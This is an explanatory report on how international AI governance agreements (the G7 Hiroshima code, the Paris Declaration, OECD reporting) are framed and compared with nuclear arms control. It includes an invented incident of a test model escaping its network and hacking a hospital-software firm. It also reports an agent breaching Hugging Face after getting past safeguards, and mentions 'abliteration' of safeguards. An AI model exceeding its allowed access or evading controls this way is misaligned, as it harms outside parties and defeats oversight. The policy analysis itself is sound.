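# Framing and urgency in international AI governance agreements, and the comparison with nuclear arms control

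## International AI agreements, frames and nuclear arms control: the basics

Since 2023, governments have made a growing number of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, opened its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and later issued a code of conduct for companies. In 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Each agreement reflects a view of the problem, an aim, and some sense of how quickly states should act. Politicians, company heads and researchers have often borrowed all three from nuclear arms control, the agreements by which rival governments limit the making, testing, holding or use of nuclear weapons. People who know both fields disagree about how well these ideas apply to AI. To follow that disagreement, readers need a few terms from international law and the study of political communication, and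 an outline of the nuclear agreements.

### Forms of agreement

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. Treaties can also be called conventions, covenants, agreements or protocols, according to Department of Justice Canada. States usually join a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound. Many treaties take effect only when enough states have ratified them, which can take decades.

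The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, although the United States and China have both signed it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, which detected two very small seismic events that day, far below the strength at which it can identify a nuclear explosion (roughly 500 tonnes of TNT). According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, replied that these data alone could not determine the cause. On-site inspections might determine it, but states can use them only once the treaty enters into force.

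A declaration sets out principles or intentions. It is generally not binding and states do not ratify it, though it may have moral or political weight. However, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* includes declarations among the instruments that can bind states, so whether a particular declaration is binding depends on its wording and what the parties intended, rather than on its title.

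A code of conduct lists practices for a group to follow. In AI, that group is mostly companies, and the codes are mostly voluntary commitments. A company that ignores such a code may damage its reputation or lose customers, but it breaks no law unless a legislature has written the same duties into a statute. In a dialogue, the parties commit to even less, because they agree only to discuss a subject and not to reach a particular outcome.

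Nuclear arms control has recently taken several of these forms. New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A week later, the Arms Control Association reports, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did, so the same limits remained as a voluntary commitment. On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. In the last point, according to the text published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*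 (2026), they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no ceiling, date or inspections.

What a state does can differ from what an agreement obliges it to do, in AI as in nuclear arms control, so this change is not simply a fall from strong to weak. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. For years, the United States and Russia relied largely on their own intelligence even though a binding treaty was in force.

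### Frames

To frame an issue is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable in a text. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), an article written to bring order to a term that many disciplines used loosely. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only one or two of these. In Entman's example, American news coverage during the Cold War presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

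What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that in the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, political leaders and the press argued over two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait fell outside this frame, so it was hardly discussed. Wording alone can also change people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease likely to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as one that would "save 200", 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die, 22 per cent preferred it.

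An invented incident shows how framing works for AI. A company is testing a new model's hacking skills on a closed network. The model reaches the internet through a badly configured connection, breaks into the servers of a firm that makes hospital software, and copies files that help it complete the test. Engineers notice after two days and shut the model down. Three commentators describe the event.

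| | Product defect | Security breach | Step towards extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A product harmed an outside firm | An intruder entered systems on which a country depends | An AI system acted beyond its makers' control |
| Cause | Poor testing | Weak protection around a dangerous capability | Developers building systems faster than they learn to control them |
| Judgement | The company was negligent | The company left something like a weapon unguarded | The developers are gambling with everyone's lives |
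| Remedy | Better tests, recall, compensation | Guard the models, keep them from enemies, warn other states | Halt or limit the most capable systems |

Each column leads to a different agreement. If an AI model is framed as a defective product, governments need common safety tests and a way to recognise one another's certificates. Much existing AI policy takes this approach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act draws on risk management from product safety law. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) likewise recommends something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. A country can gain from joining such an agreement whether or not its rivals join.

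Describing AI as a security issue points towards agreements among allies to restrict advanced chips and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This resembles nuclear non-proliferation, which aims to stop a weapon or dangerous technology from spreading. Agreements with rivals would mainly set up hotlines, so that neither side mistakes a runaway program for a deliberate attack.

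If AI is framed as an extinction risk, an agreement has to include rival states as full parties. A limit on the most capable systems fails if one state able to build them stays out, and few governments would accept a limit without some way of checking on the others. This is roughly the problem of arms control, which is why people who fear extinction so readily cite nuclear examples.

All three descriptions could be accurate at once, and nothing in the incident itself favors one over the others, but they leave out different things. Discussion of defects hardly mentions rival states, and people focused on human survival may well overlook the hospital software firm and its stolen files.

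### The two parts of urgency

Urgency is the claim that action is needed soon. It combines how soon the danger will arrive with how soon states must decide, and speakers often shift from one to the other, although the two can differ. If a danger is twenty years away and the treaty against it would take fifteen years to negotiate and bring into force, states must start within five years. Even when a danger is near, states may have reason to delay if a rushed rule would lock in the wrong remedy.

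Afina and Lewis, two arms control specialists, argued in 2023 that governments should weigh existential risks from AI step by step as evidence came in, and warned that "moving too fast to control could also do harm". They took this position partly because they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk at that time, but their warning about haste does not depend on that view. Someone who thinks the danger is real and near could still accept the warning and ask what harm a given rule would do if it turned out to be wrong.

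A technology and the danger it brings can also develop at different speeds. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this point about AI in the armed forces of nuclear states. It argues that the speed that matters for reducing risk is how quickly militaries can absorb AI into training, doctrine and routine, which organisations do slowly. An agreement reached now would therefore cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. This is a fair answer to the complaint that any text on AI will be out of date almost as soon as it is signed, but only for dangers that depend on militaries adopting AI. It does not cover the escaped model in the invented incident, which was dangerous without anyone adopting it.

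### The nuclear instruments and their state in 2026

Speakers who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have one or more of these in mind:

- **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957:** promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil sites to check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to military use.
- **Hotline, 1963:** a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis.
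- **Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963:** forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground.
- **Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970:** bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, commits those that have them to pursue disarmament, and supports peaceful use.
- **US-Soviet and US-Russian limits, early 1970s to 2026:** a succession of agreements capping the two largest arsenals, of which New START was the last.

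New START has expired, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s (*After New START*, 2026). President Trump declined to extend the treaty and called for a modernised one that includes China. China has little reason to hurry. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026), and it has long held that the other two should make deep cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that President Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers at Shenzhen. This would be similar to the 1963 hotline and much easier to agree on than warhead numbers.

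The NPT is stronger legally than politically. Its 191 parties meet every five years to review it. In May 2026 they negotiated for four weeks, through four versions of a final document, and ended without consensus for the third time in a row. The last attempts failed because the parties disagreed over how to describe Iran's nuclear programme. The treaty's obligations still apply, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters afterwards. The next review is due in 2031.

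The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and fourth drafts of that document. Negotiators removed or weakened several passages, including those on the urgency of nuclear disarmament and on a successor to New START. They also dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The conference met amid wars and attacks on nuclear facilities, so probably few delegates thought the danger was receding. But they could not agree on how fast to act, and even the softer text did not win consensus.

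### The comparison with AI in 2023

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons moved from specialist writing into ordinary politics in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of leading AI companies and many scientists. The signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside other large risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Within a month Afina and Lewis were describing this as a claim that AI is as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war, which is stronger than what the signatories had said. They had listed the two risks together without comparing their size.

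In Entman's terms, the statement is only part of a frame, because it defines a problem but names no cause and offers little remedy beyond giving the matter priority. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both proposed a more specific remedy, an international agency akin to the IAEA, as Afina and Lewis note while arguing against the idea. That proposal also implies a diagnosis, since an agency of inspectors makes sense if there is something dangerous to find and count, and if states will let the inspectors in.

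The comparison has since become a small field of study. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, on subjects from the early years of atomic science to domestic safety regulation. She selected works that make the comparison, so the count doesn't measure how common it is relative to others, such as comparisons with climate change or the discovery of fire. She judges that nuclear models appear dominant in AI governance, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and international security. She left out writing on the use of AI in nuclear and other weapons systems, which is a different subject, since a government can worry about software in its missile command without thinking that AI in general resembles nuclear weapons.

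### Kinds of evidence

Official texts show how governments named the problem and what they promised, but not whether anyone kept those promises. Reports that companies file under the G7 code provide some evidence of this, though the companies are describing their own conduct. Proposals for new institutions show which parts of the nuclear system people want to copy, and critics' arguments help to judge whether those parts fit. Nuclear history can show whether alarm and haste produced lasting agreements, though there are few cases. Formal models show mathematically how rivals would race, cheat or submit to inspection under stated assumptions, which real governments may not meet. Only surveys and experiments can test whether a frame changes what people think, since, as Entman cautioned, finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it has influenced the audience.

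## How the G7 set its aims and structure

### From a summit to a framework

The G7 leaders discussed generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They declared that they needed to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI", according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*, and they set up a forum of ministers, the Hiroshima AI Process, to do this. They also spoke of the accelerating pace of technology and of "potential gaps and fragmentation in global technology governance", according to Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards*. Both statements are about governments catching up with the technology, without naming a harm that AI might do.

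The ministers produced texts within months. In its statement of 30 October, the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents for organisations developing advanced AI, guiding principles and a longer code of conduct, and told its ministers to finish a Comprehensive Policy Framework by the end of the year. The digital ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The leaders acknowledged it five days later. Some accounts instead date the whole framework to 30 October.

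The framework consists of guiding principles, a code of conduct, a programme of joint projects, and a report on generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects data and drafts common standards. By December the ministers had extended the principles from developers to all "AI actors", including people who deploy and use the systems. On its *Documents of Achievement* page, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications treats the principles and the code as the major components. The code is the more detailed of the two and comes closest to prescribing conduct.

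### What the code asks of companies

In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7's stated aim is to encourage AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" around the world. The three adjectives were already in use in Washington. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that President Biden issued an executive order with the same three in its title on the day the code came out. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the American developer Inflection AI welcomed the code because it took the commitments that companies had made at the White House in July and extended them beyond the United States. The G7's aim therefore drew a good deal on US policy towards American companies.

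The G7 did not define the adjectives. The passage on testing comes closest to setting a standard, calling for systems that "do not pose unreasonable risks". That wording resembles product liability law, where courts ask whether a product was unreasonably dangerous. Most of the eleven actions would also be appropriate for a manufacturer.

Actions 1 and 2 deal with finding and fixing faults. Companies should test their systems and let outsiders test them too, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to discover how it fails. The testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release. Companies should also keep records of data and decisions to make faults traceable. After release, they should watch for misuse and might pay people who report weaknesses.

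Actions 3, 4 and 5 cover disclosure. A company should publish a report on every significant new release, with its evaluations, the system's limits and red-teaming results. It should tell other companies, governments and researchers about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. It should also publish its risk management policy and train its staff to follow it. Action 6 covers the physical and digital protection of model weights against theft and leaks, including by a company's own employees.

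Under actions 7, 10 and 11, companies should label AI-generated content (such as with watermarks), help to write international technical standards, and protect personal data and copyright. Under actions 8 and 9, they should give priority to safety research and to building systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education. The last request has little to do with preventing harm, and reflects the governments' wish for the industry to grow.

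The code contains no threshold, deadline or penalty. Under the code, companies should run tests, but the G7 specified no result that would oblige them to stop. In a stricter passage, the G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this is a broad prohibition, but the G7 appointed nobody to judge which systems it covers, so that judgement is left to developers.

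### Dangers the G7 named and dangers it left out

Under action 1 the G7 listed seven kinds of risk that testers should consider:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- hacking
- threats to health and safety, including through control of critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- disinformation and other threats to democracy
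- a "chain reaction" that could harm "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

The list is broad, and the item on self-copying models shows that officials had heard the arguments about loss of control by 2023. But the risks are not ranked, and a faulty hiring tool appears beside a self-replicating program. The list omits human extinction, although the heads of leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction five months before. It also omits job losses and does not mention competition between companies or between states as a cause of danger. In Entman's terms, the G7 identified the cause as developers' failure to check for problems and malicious users' actions, and its remedy follows from that.

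The code also does not cover military use. It is written for organisations that build general systems, and governments that buy AI for their armed forces had little reason to raise the matter in a text meant for companies. Pope Francis raised it as a guest at the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, where he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare.

The word "nuclear" occurs once in the code, in the item on weapons, which mentions AI as a tool that might help somebody build a nuclear weapon, not as something that resembles one. The code uses "chain reaction" in the everyday sense of one failure setting off others. The Hiroshima Process is named after the city where Japan held its summit, which was also the first to suffer an atomic attack. The G7 (2023) leaders' statement of 6 December recalls the bombing in its general opening, next to a welcome for President Zelenskyy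 of Ukraine. The leaders did not take this obvious opportunity to compare AI with nuclear weapons. The AI part of the statement, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, concerns trustworthy AI, democratic values and making different national rules work together.

The G7 wanted companies to behave well until legislators were ready, and its case for speed again did not depend on a coming catastrophe. It called AI a "rapidly evolving technology" and the code a "living document", and asked companies to follow the code as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It gave no estimate of when any of the seven risks might become serious.

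### How the G7 built the process

Because the code is voluntary, no parliament had to ratify it, and the G7 went from summit to published code in a little over five months. The code also lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way, so members could keep their different laws. This mattered because the European Union was finishing a binding AI Act and the United States had no equivalent. But the code has no legal force. Although the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, belongs to the process's own circle of supporters, it told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". CAIDP's page *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the group's recommendations, which include enforceable laws and a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control.

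The G7's presidency passes to a different member each year. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. Every host wants an achievement to announce, and this kept the process moving. Italy's ministers, for example, commissioned a way to monitor the code. But a host can also shift the focus. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the main AI text was a statement on "AI for prosperity", with a plan to help small firms adopt the technology. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that governance of the leading models was mostly absent from the discussions, and noted the statement's frequent use of "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness". Yet digital matters made up 47 per cent of all the commitments in the leaders' declarations that year, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation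 Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*.

Lawfare attributes this turn mainly to the Trump administration. Shamir and Khullar suggest that AI was improving so fast that governments preferred to compete for its benefits. Neither explanation is complete, because safety returned to the G7's agenda in 2026, when the same administration was in office and AI was improving even faster.

The G7 has no permanent staff and relies on the OECD for continuity from one presidency to the next. The OECD also has long experience of comparing countries. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked it to develop monitoring tools for the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, and opened the reporting framework in February 2025. The OECD, which does not include China, can collect and publish what companies write, but it has no inspectors and no power to make companies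 answer.

Japan created two further groups to widen support. The Friends Group, for governments that back the process, began in May 2024. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the European Union, according to 春夏冬 (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The Partners' Community, for companies and other organisations, began in February 2025 with 16 members and had 52 by October 2026, including Google, OpenAI and the World Bank. The Friends Group grows easily because governments can join without reopening the text, but this also means they endorse a code that seven governments and the EU wrote. 春夏冬 adds that a larger Friends Group does not by itself produce more reports from companies.

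The main criticism of the process is that a club of rich democracies cannot set rules for the world. Bitter observes that the G7's framework leaves out China, and considers the framework's claim to universal legitimacy an open question. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the United States and China lead in AI and leave the other G7 economies little room to influence events. She also expected the United States to take little interest in G7 pledges to include developing economies. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the digital ministers' meeting in October 2026, but only for the item on protecting children online, and the G7 and the OECD discussed AI security without them.

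Defenders can answer that a small group agrees quickly and others can join later. The events of 2023 support them, since a universal negotiation would probably not have produced eleven actions by October. But speed depends more on agreement among the members than on how few they are, because the G7 works by consensus and one refusal is enough to stop a joint text. The United States, its most powerful member, wanted the code in 2023 but was the one that refused three years later.

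### Évian and the trusted partners

In May 2026, before the leaders met, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the environmental impact of technology and would not discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*). The ministers still issued a declaration on 29 May, praising the revised reporting framework.

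On 12 June, three days before the summit opened at Évian in France, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. It cited national security because the models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone. According to Euronews (2026), this confirmed a long-standing European fear that the United States could cut off access to its most powerful technology with almost no notice.

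The leaders' discussion at Évian therefore turned to who may use the best models, a question that the 2023 code hardly touches. They considered a scheme that would give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. A diplomat told Bloomberg that officials would first check that a partner posed no risk to national security, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*, which relayed the report in Arabic. Supporters gave rivalry with China as a reason. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports one argument made to Washington, that "if you don't want China to catch up", you should set up trusted partners and exchange innovations with them.

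The 2023 code addressed the danger of badly made or misused products by asking their makers to take care, whereas the Évian talks treated the model itself as valuable and dangerous, something to keep from rivals and share with friends. This resembles non-proliferation but lacks the NPT's exchange of promises, since a trusted partner would have depended on the American government's opinion of it. President Macron tried to give Washington a motive to share, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any time, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

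Macron also wanted common standards, and spoke of a "platform" on which democracies could set them and exchange information on cybersecurity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him. He told the leaders over lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and called for an "international forum" on AI rules, Newsday (2026) reported. His appeal is striking given his position, though a company that asks governments for rules may expect to influence them.

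The leaders' joint text was more modest. In it, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most capable models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. In the passages Bitter quotes, they also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models, and asked the G7's existing group of financial cyber experts to share more information. Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but a month later Bitter still described the trusted partner scheme only as a reported initiative.

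### The dispute over a high-level group

In July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later announced that its models had done this after getting past the safeguards in an internal security test. France, as president of the G7, then pressed for a permanent arrangement. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level group that would evaluate the most advanced models and share information on risks and incidents.

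The October meeting, held online on the 20th, ended with a statement by the chair, which 春夏冬 summarises from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The risks it covers are accidents, including unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and malicious use, for hacking or for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They preferred using existing bodies, such as the OECD, the international standards organisations and a network of national AI testing institutes, to building a new one. The statement lists the high-level group as one of several options that members "were able to consider". The group would help four separate G7 groups, on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, to coordinate, particularly if something serious develops fast.

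A chair's statement commits only the chair. On 4 November, Le Hénanff told the French Senate why there was no joint one. The United States was not ready to sign a statement with the other six, she explained, and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. Politico Europe reported her testimony along with a reply from an anonymous White House official, and UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relayed both. The official described the French proposal as vaguely defined and warned of unnecessary bureaucracy. He or she pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, an American body that brings government and industry together. (The administration had by then begun to call AI "super intelligence".)

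The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Le Hénanff described a group that would evaluate models, which requires engineers, computers and access to the models. The group in the chair's statement would keep officials from different ministries in touch, which requires a mailing list and regular meetings. A government could reasonably ask which of these groups it was joining. Still, the United States could have proposed a narrower mandate, and there is no report that it did. Its request to wait suggests that it objected to the timing as well as the design. The French wanted an arrangement in place before the next incident, while the Americans wanted to finish their own review first and remain free to act on it.

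Le Hénanff regretted the outcome and promised to carry on "as Europeans", according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek account of the Politico report. She proposed that the G7 resume its talks in December.

### The Paris Declaration

Five days after her testimony, on Monday 9 November, Macron convened about fifty participants in Paris and by video, including heads of government, company chiefs and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. They produced a text that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government published it on Government.nl the next day, with the list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

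Nine states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only four of them belong to the G7. The other G7 members, Germany, Italy and the United States, did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta, whose AI chiefs had been guests at Évian, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

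The companies promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support evaluation by independent experts. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, but did not promise a remedy. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

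Much of this repeats the 2023 code, but some of it is new. Loss of control, which the code addressed only through self-copying models, is now named alongside "model misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend). The shutdown promise is also new, and it covers models that a company has not released, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. It is weaker than the duty to terminate that CAIDP asked for in 2025, because it requires companies to be able to shut a model down but does not say when they must do so. The signatories said nothing about military use, and the only nuclear reference is again to weapons that someone might make with AI's help.

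The declaration's most forceful sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it requires nothing where a country has none. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026), and neither does the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

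The signatories set no deadline, so nobody will be able to show that they are late. This is odd given that they refer to "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". Macron wrote that day that AI was advancing very fast and had already shown real risks to collective security, in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduced. In 2023 the leaders had been in a hurry to understand the technology. By late 2026 there were incidents to cite, and the case for acting soon was much stronger.

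France most likely moved the substance of its proposal to a gathering where no single government had a veto, while keeping the G7 route open. The declaration covers the same two subjects as Le Hénanff's proposal, evaluation and incidents. Its sentence on how frontier models cross borders, so that their opportunities and risks are "inherently global", matches one in the chair's statement of 20 October almost word for word. In place of the high-level group, the signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Neither they nor the French presidency called the declaration a replacement for the blocked G7 text. The signatories list the Hiroshima process and the Évian meeting among their groundwork, and Le Hénanff was still planning G7 talks for December when the Paris meeting must already have been in preparation.

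The United States did not sign the declaration, but American specialists could still help to work out common tests under it. The signatories want to rely on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of national testing institutes that the G7 ministers also had in mind. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that the United States has stayed in the network. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20 when Britain presides over it in 2027. The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so working through it would partly answer the complaint about a rich democracies' club, but many more governments could object.

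## What company reports to the G7 code show

Companies and other organisations have been answering the OECD's questionnaire since February 2025, and their answers are the main record of what followed from the G7's code.

### How the reporting framework works

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, based on the code's eleven actions. The sections covered risk evaluation, security, public documentation, management and incidents, the labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Some questions needed only a yes or no, but many required a description. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) gives an estimate of three to four hours to complete the questionnaire.

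An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that this excludes organisations in as many as 13 countries whose governments have joined the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Otherwise the OECD is not selective. It defines advanced AI broadly and accepts reports from organisations that only use it. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea have both reported.

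The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full on its website, under that organisation's name. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided links that work. Unlike IAEA inspectors, they do not assess the substance of the answers, and the organisation itself attests to their accuracy.

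The OECD's one sanction is that it may remove an organisation from its public list of participants if the organisation gave false information or acted contrary to its report. OECD staff don't verify answers, so somebody else, such as a journalist or an employee, would normally have to discover the discrepancy. The OECD also warns that being listed does not certify compliance with the code.

### Who has reported

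| Stage | Date | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | July to September 2024 | 20, in ten countries |
| Pledges at the launch | 7 February 2025 | 13 |
| First reports published | By the end of April 2025 | 19 |
| First round complete | December 2025 | 25 |
| Pledges to use version 2.0 | May 2026 | 55 |
| Second round so far | 30 November 2026 | 35 |

The G7's Italian presidency described the trial in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Six American and seven Japanese companies pledged at the launch to report, and Digital Policy Alert lists them in *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve had reported by the end of April and the last, Amazon, did so in October, which is a good record for a voluntary scheme.

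The pledges of 2026 have been kept less well. On 28 May the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which is simpler, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and users, and covers AI agents. Organisations that reported by 1 September would be included in the next analysis. The announcement, OECD (2026), names 55 organisations that had promised to take part. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, but only about 20 of the 55 organisations had reported by the end of November.

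The OECD then listed 60 reports from 44 organisations. Sixteen organisations had reported in both rounds, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine of the 25 that reported in the first round did not report in the second, although the OECD's rules required participants to report at least every twelve months. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine.

Participation also seems to depend on which government is recruiting. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and nine of the 25 organisations in the first round were Japanese, while none was French. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, ten of the 35 were French, most of them small firms little known outside their industries. Their participation broadens the scheme but adds little information about the models that worried the leaders at Évian.

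Meta, xAI, Apple, Nvidia and Mistral AI have never reported. Meta and Mistral were among the 17 organisations that helped the OECD design the questionnaire, and Mistral was also among those that pledged in May 2026. No Chinese developer is on the list, though the eligibility rule would probably exclude most of them. The OECD estimates that reporting takes a few hours, so the workload is unlikely to explain why companies as large as Meta or Apple haven't reported. They may see little to gain, or may not want to put their practices in writing, but the list doesn't include reasons for not reporting.

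### What the OECD found in the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, summarises the practices described in reports from 20 organisations, under the seven headings of the questionnaire. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now gives the number of reports analysed as 25, but this must be a mistake, because five of those reports appeared only between October and December.

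The organisations said they assessed risk using a mixture of measurements and expert judgement. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. Larger technology firms looked more at risks to society and had more advanced evaluation methods, while smaller ones concentrated on dangers in their own sector. A few organisations were considering the security problems that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) might bring.

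Many organisations reported red-teaming and using AI tools to test other AI systems. They also described secure test environments, staged product releases, incident response plans and exchanging information about threats with other companies. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures".

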